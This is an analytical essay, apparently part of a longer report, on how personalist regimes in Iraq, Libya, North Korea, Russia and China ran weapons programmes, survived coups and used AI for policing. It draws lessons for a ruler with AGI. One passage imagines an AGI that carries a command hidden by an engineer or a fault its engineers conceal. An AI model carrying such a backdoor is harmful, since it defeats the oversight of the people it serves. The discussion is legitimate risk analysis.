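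Saddam's measures to prevent coups made his army fight badly. In the first years of the war with Iran, which he started in September 1980, officers who showed initiative could look dangerous to him, and they needed his approval for small decisions. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he let his generals plan and train more freely because losing the war had become a bigger danger to him than his own officers. They retook the peninsula two years later. He had no equally visible sign that his nuclear programme was failing.

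### What the scientists told Saddam

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used archives and interviews to reconstruct the Iraqi and Libyan programmes in her book *Unclear Physics*. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) summarises her argument that personalist dictators weaken formal institutions to keep power in their own hands, and then lack the organisations they need to plan, run and review a complicated technical project.

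Saddam wanted the bomb more urgently after Israel destroyed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981. He gave the work to Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had detained for well over a year after Jafar asked him to release a colleague, Hussain al-Shahristani, who refused to work on weapons. Al-Shahristani was tortured and stayed in prison until he escaped in 1991, so Iraqi scientists knew what could happen to them if they refused.

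In 1985, the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. They shouted at each other and reorganised the programme, but nobody told Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, run by Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the whole weapons programme. Kamel was notorious for his brutality and threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but he never carried out the threat.

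Saddam knew no nuclear science and heard only what his scientists chose to tell him. He realised this and looked for other sources of information, with mixed results. The rival agencies that protected him from a coup were little help, because they blamed each other for every problem and he could not judge who was right. His scientists, in turn, did not always know what he wanted.

Saddam also kept his own plans secret. By most accounts, the defence minister and the army's chief of staff learned of the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 only after it had begun, so they could not warn him that it would bring on a war before the bomb was ready. After the invasion, Iraq started a crash programme, and that autumn Kamel told Saddam that Iraq was close to having a weapon, which was untrue.

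Libya did worse. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and his scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without results. Many of them often did not turn up for work, and the government could not simply dismiss them, partly because it had so few scientists.

### Hymans on why such regimes mismanage big projects

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, tries to explain this pattern in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). All seven states that began nuclear weapons projects between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, taking seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took 17 years on average. Three scholars review the book, and Hymans replies, in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013).

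Hymans argues that nuclear projects run well when managers respect scientists as professionals by giving them ample resources, letting them control how they work and winning their emotional commitment, usually through national pride. Whether managers do so depends largely on the kind of state. In what Hymans calls a legal-rational state, rules and established offices restrain a leader who wants to meddle. In a neo-patrimonial state, officials owe their posts to a patron, and the leader can interfere as he likes. In The Diplomat (2012), Hymans blames the slowdown mainly on neo-patrimonial states' politicised bureaucracies, which stifle professional work.

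The reviews allow a rough test. Matthew Fuhrmann's review lists the ten states in Hymans's data that score low on an index of government capacity. Four of them got the bomb, compared with six of the other seven. If the kind of state made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Hymans calls the index very crude.

Fuhrmann also notes that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial when it built the bomb, yet ran the second most efficient project in history, and that China succeeded under Mao. Hymans replies that "institutions are not destiny". In China, General Nie Rongzhen shielded the scientists from political interference, and the project did best when Mao's more bureaucratic rivals had the upper hand. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because its defenders can credit any success it did not predict to a clever manager.

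Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, disputes Hymans's reading of Iraq, arguing that Saddam's meddling came too late to explain the programme's failure. Saddam mostly left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on an unproven technique for enriching uranium. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and a strong industrial base.

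Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how Kamel's takeover affected the project. According to a 2013 review for the Carnegie Endowment, Hymans thinks the project was slowly making headway in the 1980s until the takeover stifled it. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it began to make some progress after the reorganisation. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. She believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, whereas Kampani concludes from Hymans's book that Iraq never came close.

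Nobody can know what would have happened without the invasion. But Kamel's purchases suggest that appointing relatives can sometimes help a project, because a son-in-law may dare to break a rule that an ordinary manager would be afraid to break. Way and Weeks found that personalist regimes seem more likely than others to want the bomb. Iraq's failure is weak evidence that such regimes can't build one.

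### Chemical weapons and the people who might have objected

Kampani asks why the same government succeeded with chemical weapons and ballistic missiles. One reason is that chemical weapons are easier to make. Armies had used mustard gas in the First World War, and Iraq could buy chemicals and equipment from foreign companies, including West German ones. Saddam could also find out whether the weapons worked, because commanders at the front saw the effects of a gas shell within hours. He had no such quick check on a scientist who promised an unspecified breakthrough in five years.

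Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and the nerve agent tabun from 1984. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken. Estimates of the number killed, mostly civilians, range from about 3,200 to 5,000. In 1987, Saddam had put Ali Hassan al-Majid, another of his cousins, in charge of every civil, military and security body in the region. At the time of the Halabja attack, al-Majid was directing a campaign against the Kurds in which Iraqi forces gassed and destroyed villages and shot tens of thousands of prisoners.

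Saddam's generals had the best chance of being heard, because he listened to them more after 1986. But gas helped them win battles, including the one for Faw, so most had no military reason to object. Ministers were in a weaker position. In 1982, Saddam had his health minister executed, officially for importing a harmful drug. According to a widely repeated account, the real reason was that the minister had suggested Saddam step down temporarily so that Iran would make peace.

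Foreign governments did little to stop Iraq from using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had signed the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons in war, and in 1986 the UN Security Council condemned Iraq by name but imposed no penalty. The United States and several other governments did not want Iran to win.

Some of the Kurdish militiamen who worked for the Iraqi government helped villagers escape the round-ups. They had no say in the campaign, but they were present and could let people get away.

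### Secrets after 1991

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors worked in Iraq to find and destroy its banned weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them itself in 1991 and kept poor records. Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction. Iraqi officials then led the inspectors to boxes of documents on a farm and claimed that Kamel had hidden them there without the government's knowledge. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after receiving a pardon, and relatives killed him within days.

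In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) writes that Saddam had to choose between further admissions and continued denial, and that either would make the UN less likely to lift its sanctions. She finds that "pervasive principal-agent problems" made the choice harder, because his officials did not reliably carry out his policy. He also had a personal reason to obstruct inspectors, whose searches for hidden weapons brought them close to the agencies that guarded him.

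Officers whom the Americans questioned after the 2003 invasion said that several senior commanders had believed until late 2002 that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons, and were dismayed when Saddam told them it had none. The habits that protected him from his own officers also helped convince foreign governments that he was hiding these weapons.

### How North Korea built the bomb

Hymans's argument implies that North Korea should have failed too, since one family has controlled it since 1948. Kampani wrote in 2013 that the country had been "hugely unsuccessful" at building reliable warheads and accurate long-range missiles. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, thought scepticism about North Korea's near-term prospects might be healthy, and Hymans endorsed his comments.

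North Korea was slow to develop a bomb. It began pursuing one around 1980, and its first test, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. But by September 2017 it had tested five more, the last probably more than a hundred times as powerful as the first. Han reports that it can now make enough material for 7 to 18 additional weapons a year. These figures are uncertain because North Korea expelled the last international inspectors in 2009.

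Persistence explains much of North Korea's success. Its nuclear programme continued under three rulers, while Saddam's lasted little more than a decade before a war he had provoked destroyed it. The United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and the two governments reached an agreement instead. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan also helped by supplying centrifuge technology.

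The Kims may also have managed their scientists better than Saddam managed his. Kim Jong Un, who took over in 2011, gave them new apartment blocks and public honours. Most test flights of the Musudan missile failed in 2016, but a year later engineers were flying larger missiles with a different engine. This treatment resembles the resources and national pride on Hymans's list, though outsiders know little about how much control the scientists have over their work.

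Kim could also see for himself when a missile test ended with the missile falling into the sea, while Saddam never had that kind of information about his centrifuges. Kim does not forgive every failure. When a new destroyer tipped over in front of him at its launch in May 2025, he called the accident a criminal act, and the authorities arrested several officials.

Hymans's theory therefore explains the delay better than the outcome. A ruler who can stay in power for decades can wait for a badly run project to succeed. He might be able to wait for AGI too, unless a rival's system had made his own useless by the time it was built.

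### Party, army and family

North Korea's ruling Workers' Party of Korea is powerful but does not constrain the Kims. Article 9 of the current constitution puts all the state's activities under the party's leadership, while the preamble makes the "monolithic leadership system of the leader" a fundamental principle (*Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, translated by Pyongyang Examiner, 2026). In Geddes's terms, the party supports one man's rule.

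The Kims use the party mainly to control officials. One of its departments vets appointments throughout the state, and its political officers serve alongside commanders in the army. A separate military security service watches both. An officer who wanted to plot would have to avoid all three, much as Iraqi officers had to avoid Saddam's rival agencies. But the party also gives North Korea an organisation that can outlive a leader.

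Kim Jong Il relied more on the army, under his "military first" policy, and governed through the National Defence Commission. His son, Kim Jong Un, revived the party's meetings and in 2016 replaced the commission with a State Affairs Commission, which he chairs. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), the party remains his real source of power.

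North Korea's first succession took many years to prepare. Kim Il Sung presented his son Kim Jong Il to a party congress in 1980 and gave him command of the army in 1991, three years before his death. Kim Jong Il had much less time to prepare his successor. His son Kim Jong Un made his public debut in September 2010, still in his twenties, and inherited power in December 2011. He took command of the army within two weeks, dismissed its chief of staff in July 2012, and had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, who had been helping to guide him, executed in December 2013.

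As far as outsiders know, nobody contested control of the nuclear programme during either succession. Selectorate theory suggests that insiders might accept a young heir because he is likely to keep many of his father's supporters, whereas an outsider would choose his own. But Jang's execution shows that a new ruler may soon turn on the people who helped him take over.

### An order that outlasts the ruler

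North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly unanimously passed a new nuclear law on 8 September 2022 (IFANS, *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*). The law confirms that only Kim can decide to use nuclear weapons. But if an enemy attack endangers his system for commanding them, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

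Ordering nuclear retaliation in advance is a precommitment, a decision made now to prevent a different choice later. If a foreign strike killed Kim, his surviving commanders would have little reason to retaliate, since a nuclear attack would probably get them killed too. They might prefer to negotiate, and an enemy who expected this could think it safe to kill him. Because Kim will not be there to overrule his commanders, he has to give the order in advance and let his enemies know.

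The threat works even if they only half believe it. Suppose an attacker would gain G by killing Kim and lose C if North Korea retaliated, and that the chance of retaliation is p. The attacker holds back if

$$p\,C > G$$

If the loss were fifty times the gain, a 2% chance of retaliation would be enough to remove the incentive.

The danger is a false alarm, because a power failure, a cyberattack or a coup might cut Kim off and look like an enemy strike. If, for illustration, the chance of a mistaken launch were 1% a year, it would be about 18% over twenty years. Nobody outside North Korea knows how the clause would work. "Automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders, in which case they could still refuse to launch, and Kim would still have the problem of reluctant commanders.

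Cheong Seong-chang, a South Korean researcher quoted in the Taipei Times (2022), notes that Kim needs no law to launch a strike, and thinks the law serves to justify one in advance. Davenport doubts that a law passed by a largely symbolic legislature would stop Pyongyang from changing its policy. Both are right that Kim can ignore the law while he lives, but the clause concerns the people who would survive him.

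Saddam had tried something similar during the Gulf War. Iraq told UN inspectors in 1995 that commanders had advance authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. Because this was secret at the time, it could not deter his enemies.

North Korea has since put its nuclear policy into the constitution, first in September 2023 and in more detail in March 2026. South Korea released the 2026 text in May, and North Korea published its own version in November (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission and lets him delegate the authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation.

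The Institute for the Study of War treats delegation under Article 89 as a new development. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges it "highly probable" that the article only makes existing plans public, since the 2022 law already provided for Kim's loss of control. The 2022 clause supports that reading, but it is meant to take effect when Kim can no longer make decisions, whereas Article 89 requires him to choose to hand over authority.

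Delegation also conflicts with coup-proofing, because anyone who can launch a nuclear weapon without Kim is a possible rival. Bulin points out in *North Korea’s constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that Kim appoints the members of the nuclear command himself, but this does not guarantee their loyalty, since Saddam also chose Kamel himself. A machine with standing orders would seem to solve the problem, since if it worked as intended it would have no ambitions of its own and would still carry out its orders after Kim's death. But it would also remove the last people who could recognise a false alarm and decide not to fire.

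### Who could order, refuse and remove

| | Iraq's nuclear programme | Iraq's chemical weapons | North Korea's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order it? | Saddam, then Kamel on his behalf | Saddam, and al-Majid in the Kurdish north | Kim, or the nuclear command if he delegates authority |
| Who had to carry it out? | Scientists, engineers and buyers abroad | Pilots, gun crews and factory staff | Missile crews and their commanders |
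| Who could refuse? | Scientists, at the risk of prison, though many could stall | Individuals, in secret | Crews and commanders, at the risk of their lives |
| Who could remove the person giving the order? | Saddam could remove Kamel, but nobody could lawfully remove Saddam in practice | Saddam could remove al-Majid | Nobody, short of a coup or a foreign attack |

North Korea's 2026 constitution removed the assembly's power to recall Kim Jong Un as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and it lets him dismiss the assembly's leaders between sessions. The recall power had no practical value, because the assembly approves whatever Kim proposes. 38 North cautions that the party's current charter is not available, so it is unclear how his state powers fit with the party's rules.

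### Faults that engineers dare not report

Scientists had misled other rulers before Saddam. In 1951, Juan Perón announced that the physicist Ronald Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion on an island in Patagonia. The claim was false, and Perón gave up on Richter only after sending other scientists to inspect the work. Kampani argues from cases like these that political leaders lack the expertise to judge their experts and so depend on institutions that check the work, and that secrecy prevents those institutions from checking weapons programmes.

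A secret AGI project would have the same weakness. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system has a serious fault, and that the engineers would find such a fault four times in five. If they report a share r of the faults they find, the chance that the system is faulty when the ruler hears of no problem is

$$\frac{0.3\,(1-0.8r)}{0.3\,(1-0.8r)+0.7}$$

With honest engineers (r = 1), this is about 8%. If fear stops nine reports out of ten (r = 0.1), it is about 28%, so the ruler has learned almost nothing from the lack of bad news. He cannot easily find out which figure applies, because frightened engineers have good reason to claim they are being honest.

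The ruler could see how well an AGI translated documents or planned deliveries, as Saddam could see the effects of gas. He would have no ordinary way to observe a fault that appeared only in a coup or a war, so it would be more like the missing centrifuges. The system might, for example, wrongly identify a loyal general as a plotter, or obey a command that one of its engineers had hidden in it. Its good everyday performance could lead him to trust it in a coup or a war too.

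An AGI might help a ruler assess other projects. It could have read the Iraqi programme's purchase records and test results and told Saddam in 1987 that there would be no breakthrough. But the engineers who trained the AGI would also choose its tests and decide which results the ruler saw, so it would be a poor check on itself. The ruler could set up a rival team to look for faults, though Saddam's rival agencies mostly produced accusations that he could not assess. Protecting engineers who report problems would probably work better if they trusted the ruler to do so, but Iraqi scientists who remembered al-Shahristani's arrest would have had good reason not to.

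The hidden failures in Iraq's nuclear programme wasted money and years, but they probably made its neighbours safer because the programme produced no bomb. A state could, however, use a faulty AGI to select suspects and advise on wars while the only people who knew about the fault kept quiet.

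## Russia under Putin and the Wagner mutiny of 2023

Vladimir Putin has led Russia as president or prime minister since 1999. Unlike Saddam Hussein and the Kims, he let an associate command a private army: Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg caterer who ran a mercenary company called the Wagner Group. In June 2023, Prigozhin took over a military headquarters and sent a column of troops towards Moscow. He turned back after about a day, but most of the forces that should have stopped him had stood aside. The data set by Geddes, Wright and Frantz lists Russia as personalist, so the mutiny is a good test of what a one-man ruler still needs from armed men.

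### A private army on the state's payroll

Wagner began in 2014 as a volunteer battalion in eastern Ukraine and later fought in Syria and several African countries. It was private mainly in name. Most of its money and equipment came from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to *Wagner’s March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The justice ministry let Prigozhin recruit convicts. Before the war the Kremlin denied any link to his projects, but The Moscow Times' *We Were Called in for a Meeting and Handed Weapons* (2023) reports that Putin admitted after the mutiny that the state had paid for them.

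The analyst Nikolai Petrov told The Moscow Times (2024) that Putin gave Prigozhin so much power partly because they were close and partly because the offensive in Ukraine was losing momentum and needed Wagner's men. Prigozhin used his new fame to accuse the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, of incompetence and of leaving his troops short of ammunition.

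In June 2023, the defence ministry ordered all private military companies to sign contracts with it by 1 July. The Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre, reports that this would have deprived Prigozhin of his protection and much of his income. He was also becoming easier to replace. Since January, the government had been telling state enterprises to set up military companies of their own, and the army was holding off a Ukrainian counteroffensive without Wagner. Putin approved the contracts, and Prigozhin no longer had close contact with him.

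### The march and the forces that stood aside

On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin claimed that the army had shelled a Wagner camp, which the ministry denied, and announced a "march for justice". By morning his men had taken, without a fight, the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, the main command centre for the war in Ukraine. A column of a few thousand men with tanks and anti-aircraft weapons drove north. In a televised address, translated in Meduza's *We're faced with a betrayal* (2023), Putin called the march an armed mutiny and appealed to fighters who he said had been "lured into this criminal venture".

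The Russian journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, writing for CEPA, an American policy institute, describe how the security forces behaved. The table combines their account with other reports.

| Force | What it did on 24 June |
|---|---|
| Air force | Attacked the column, and lost several aircraft and at least 12 airmen |
| Army garrisons in Rostov and Voronezh | Did not oppose the column |
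| Federal Security Service (FSB) in Rostov | Barricaded itself in its headquarters |
| FSB officers assigned to watch Wagner | Did nothing |
| FSB in Moscow | Called on Wagner's fighters to arrest Prigozhin |
| National Guard in the Rostov region | Kept out of Wagner's way |
| Akhmat, a Chechen unit | Declared itself ready to fight, but did not engage Wagner |
| Troops near Moscow | Blocked the river crossings, which the column never reached in force |

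In *Akhmat to the rescue* (2023), Georgy Aleksandrov writes that the Chechen unit was the only one in Russia to declare itself ready to put down the mutiny.

Analysts offer three explanations for this passivity. *Prigozhin’s mutiny as a stress test for the Putin system* (2023), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, emphasises the lack of clear orders and of troops, and suggests there may also have been some reluctance to obey. Borogan and Soldatov think the generals were afraid of misjudging whether Putin still protected Prigozhin, who had insulted the army's leaders for months without punishment. If the two men then made a deal, an officer who had shed blood might have taken the blame.

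Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, instead attributes younger officers' conduct on 24 June to sympathy with the mutiny and compares it to a "go slow" strike. These officers rose after reforms under Shoigu's predecessor discharged 80% of colonels and 70% of majors, and they owed Shoigu nothing.

Sympathy probably mattered less than uncertainty. The FSB had no career grievance against Shoigu, yet it behaved much like the army. *The downfall of Prigozhin*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, also notes that no army or security unit defected as a whole. A lack of troops explains even less, because Rostov and Voronezh both have important garrisons, as an analyst told the German broadcaster DW.

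### The deal and Prigozhin's death

Prigozhin negotiated with the Kremlin throughout the march. According to Crisis Group (2023), the talks continued until his troops were poised to enter Moscow. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered the final terms, under which Wagner would turn back, Prigozhin would move to Belarus and prosecutors would drop the charges. Prigozhin said his men had come within 200 km of Moscow, but the timeline published by Russia Matters puts some of them in Kolomna, about 120 km from the city.

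Prigozhin did not get Shoigu or Gerasimov dismissed. Moscow would have been a much harder target than Rostov, since it had thousands of elite security officers and planes were bringing in paratroopers. Wagner also relied on the defence ministry for ammunition, according to an expert quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian security officers had no desire to fight Wagner mercenaries* (2023), and a private army that the state supplies can't fight the state for long.

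Jack Watling, writing for RUSI, explains that no powerful group joined the mutiny because rival factions had men in the same organisations, and nobody could predict which side those men would take. Whoever moved first might have broken the government, but could not count on surviving afterwards.

Prigozhin died on 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, when an explosion brought down his private jet. The Kremlin denied any part in the crash. Few outside observers believe the denial, but nobody has disproved it. *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2023) concludes that the mutiny damaged Putin's image too severely for him to carry on as if nothing had happened.

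### Why a ruler's clique stays loyal

Geddes expects members of a personalist leader's clique to support him in normal times, because they are likely to fall with him. She draws on a study of African regimes by Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that such insiders live off their posts and share in the regime's corruption. Of the 51 personalist regimes in her 1999 data, only four lasted more than a short time after the dictator died or lost power.

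In Geddes's account, the clique's game differs from the one between factions of a ruling party in two ways. A faction that loses its place in a clique does much worse, since it may face poverty, exile, prison or assassination. The leader's faction may also gain by excluding others, because it then shares the spoils among fewer people. Geddes gives no numbers for this version. The table below uses her payoffs for the party game but changes the bottom left cell from 3, 9 to invented values of −10, 11. The rival faction's payoff comes first.

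| | Leader's faction in office | Leader's faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival faction in office** | 8, 10 | 5, 1 |
| **Rival faction out of office** | −10, 11 | 0, 0 |

Neither faction would give up office voluntarily, so the clique holds together. But unlike in the party game, the leader's faction gets more from ruling alone than from sharing, and a faction he excludes would be better off if the whole regime fell.

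This fits Prigozhin well, because the contract order threatened to exclude him. Suppose a mutiny that restored his position was worth 8 to him, a failed one −20, and accepting exclusion −10. Mutiny was then the better choice if he thought it had more than a 36% chance of success. With the same payoffs from mutiny, a party official who would still get 3 after losing his post would need a chance of more than 82%. Harsh treatment of people who are excluded keeps insiders loyal while they have a place, but it also gives them a reason to fight when they are about to lose it. Most insiders lack the means to do so, but Prigozhin had an army.

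The other insiders mostly behaved as Geddes would expect, since none of them openly joined Prigozhin. Wealthy businessmen had particular reason not to, because, as OSW points out, only the president guarantees their property. But few insiders did much to defend Putin, and some left Moscow or sent their families abroad. OSW says almost all regional governors declared their support after his address, often in similar words. Janes (2023), a defence intelligence company, thinks Sergei Kiriyenko of the presidential administration probably coordinated these statements. The San Juan Daily Star reports that the political analyst Mikhail Vinogradov timed the governors' posts that Saturday for an "oath rating" and found that 21 of more than 80 governors had posted nothing. The counts may differ because OSW included later statements.

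One of the silent governors was Alexei Dyumin, Putin's former bodyguard, whom Prigozhin had often praised. Komin reports a rumour that Dyumin negotiated with Prigozhin, so his silence did not necessarily mean disloyalty. The governor's office denied the rumour.

Geddes's game covers only the choice between staying in office and leaving it, and an insider could stay in office during the mutiny by waiting at home. It therefore predicts that a clique won't desert its leader, but not that it will protect him. The mutiny was also an easy test of her theory, because it lasted one day and Russia could still pay its officials and soldiers. She expects personalist regimes to be in most danger when they can no longer do so. By July, according to ECFR's *Fighting spirit*, the mutiny had strengthened support for Putin among the technocrats who run the economy, many of whom had backed him only for lack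 of an alternative.

### What Putin changed

On 27 June, Putin thanked the army, the National Guard and the FSB for keeping order during the mutiny (*Address to Defence Ministry, National Guard, Federal Security Service, Interior Ministry*, 2023). The defence ministry took over Wagner's heavy weapons. In August, General Sergei Surovikin, whom Prigozhin had wanted as chief of the General Staff, lost his command of the air force. Putin kept Shoigu as defence minister until May 2024, then moved him to the Security Council and replaced him with Andrei Belousov, an economist.

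Putin also strengthened the National Guard, which answers directly to him. Its head, Viktor Zolotov, once led his bodyguards. *Russia arming National Guard with heavy weaponry to 'ensure regime security'*, by Forces News, cites a British estimate that the Guard has up to 200,000 frontline personnel. A law signed on 4 August 2023 allowed it to have heavy weapons, and by September 2024 Zolotov said it had tanks, self-propelled artillery and rocket launchers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s National Guard Revives Tank Units, Chief Says* (2024).

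Tanks would help the National Guard if it lacked firepower in June 2023, but not if its officers were waiting to see who won. A Guard with tanks could also threaten Putin, and he seems to have hedged against that risk. In July 2023, another law let governors form their own armed units, which The Moscow Times (2023) counted as a setback for Zolotov, the Guard's commander, and part of a wider fragmentation of the security services. Saddam Hussein also used rival forces to protect himself from coups. Borogan and Soldatov argue that officers learned from the deal with Prigozhin to stay out of quarrels within Putin's circle, and heavier weapons would not make them more willing to intervene.

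### Russia's state-backed AI

Russia's main AI developer is Sber, the country's largest bank. The state owns just over half of it, and Herman Gref, a former minister under Putin, has run it since 2007. Sber drafted the national AI strategy that Putin approved in 2019. In November 2025, Putin told the government and his administration to set up a national headquarters for generative AI, and said that Russia must not depend on foreign models. Yandex, the leading search company, is private, but Russian investors bought it from its Dutch parent in 2024 in a sale that needed the government's approval. Kiriyenko's son runs VK, the largest social network. None of these companies could easily refuse an order from the Kremlin, so the state would control an AGI built by any of them.

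In November 2025, Sber published the weights of a 702-billion-parameter version of GigaChat, its main family of models, and compared it with a DeepSeek model from that March, which by then was well behind the best systems. Yandex has said it began training one of its larger models from the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model. As of October 2026, no Russian developer has shown a system that competes with the leading American or Chinese ones.

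Chips are the main obstacle. The United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion. Some still arrive through other countries, but nobody has published a reliable count. The strategy's 2024 update put the combined power of Russian supercomputers at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of one exaflop by 2030. By the standard measure for supercomputers, one exaflop equals roughly 20,000 to 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The American company xAI had 100,000 chips of that generation in a single data centre in 2024.

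Russia has gone further with drones, which carry out many attacks in Ukraine that once needed artillery or infantry. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could search for and choose targets on its own, using an Nvidia computing module. Ukraine is a party to the war, but it published details of the drone's parts. Ground robots have done less well. In 2024, Russian troops sent tracked robots with grenade launchers into an attack near the village of Berdychi, and Ukrainian drones destroyed them. Most drones still have human pilots, and Russia has kept recruiting tens of thousands of soldiers a month. In Moscow, face-recognition cameras identify protesters and men avoiding the draft, but police officers make the arrests.

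### Who could order, refuse and remove

| | Wagner | Army and security services | State-backed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order its use? | Prigozhin, within limits set by Putin | Putin, through rival chiefs | Putin, through Sber and other companies |
| Who had to carry the order out? | Wagner's fighters | Officers, pilots and police | Engineers, and the officials who use the results |
| Who could refuse? | The fighters, and most did not march | Commanders, by waiting | Engineers, by leaving the country |
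| Who could remove the person giving the order? | Putin, but not safely until the mutiny was over | Putin could dismiss any chief, but nobody could lawfully remove Putin in practice | Putin could replace Gref |

### The mutiny with automated forces

If Putin had controlled a large force of armed drones that needed no pilots, officers' fear of being blamed later would not have held back an attack, and the column might not have got past Voronezh. But the drones would still have needed orders. OSW found that the security services had none, and the Washington Post reported that Putin seemed paralysed for the first hours, so his own hesitation would still have caused delay. He could have avoided this with standing orders to attack any armed column heading for Moscow, but the drones might then have bombed his own reinforcements, since Wagner drove the same Russian vehicles as the army.

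Automation could equally have helped Prigozhin. British intelligence estimated that about 8,000 Wagner fighters mutinied, while Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men. Many fighters had no warning of the mutiny and did not know which side to take. If his force had been made up of machines that obeyed only him, all of it would have marched.

Whether Putin could have had such machines depends on who could have switched them off. Wagner would have had to stop within days or weeks for lack of ammunition, whereas the defence ministry could have disabled drones in minutes if it controlled their software. Putin would then have had to trust the ministry with a switch that could also disable his own defences. He could have kept the switch himself, but he had hired Wagner because he needed a force that could fight without his close attention.

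## China's AI policing and the officials who act on it

China's police, like Moscow's, use cameras to identify people and officers to arrest them, but on a much larger scale. Enough of their budgets and purchases are public for researchers to measure some of the results. The best evidence ends in 2020, when police systems could match a face or a keyword but were poor at judging what a conversation meant. Because China is a single-party state, the findings apply most directly to that form of rule.

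### Unrest and purchases of facial recognition

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy AI and whether the AI then reduces unrest. From almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they identified 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from makers of facial recognition. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

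The paper compared prefectures, administrative areas the size of a city and its surroundings. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. On the paper's averages, roughly 18 more episodes of unrest led to 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

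Unrest and police purchases could rise together for another reason, such as a booming local economy. Beraja and colleagues therefore also looked only at unrest that they could predict from local weather, because thunder or heavy rain may affect whether a crowd gathers but has little direct effect on what the police buy. This method gave a larger effect on purchases, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

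It is hard to tell whether police purchases of AI reduce unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied how prefectures responded to weather that favours unrest. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where police had already bought one standard deviation more AI. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that the calmer prefectures were simply better run.

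The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that ranges from almost no effect to about a half. The count of unrest also depends on what journalists reported, although Beraja and colleagues found similar levels in counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Their most direct evidence on dependence comes from police recruitment. A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring significantly fewer people, and more of its recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The force did not necessarily shrink, but these changes suggest that the police needed fewer people on the street and more people to decide which of the system's matches deserved a response.

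The police also helped pay for the industry. Firms that won police contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers.

### Arrests and welfare spending

Xu (2020) studies an older surveillance system in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*. Xu argues that a dictator struggles to tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied, because both hide their views. Unable to arrest the right people, the dictator keeps the dissatisfied quiet with welfare and other benefits that reach everyone. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

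Xu tested this using China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The project's first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the police in his home town, who sent officers to stop him.

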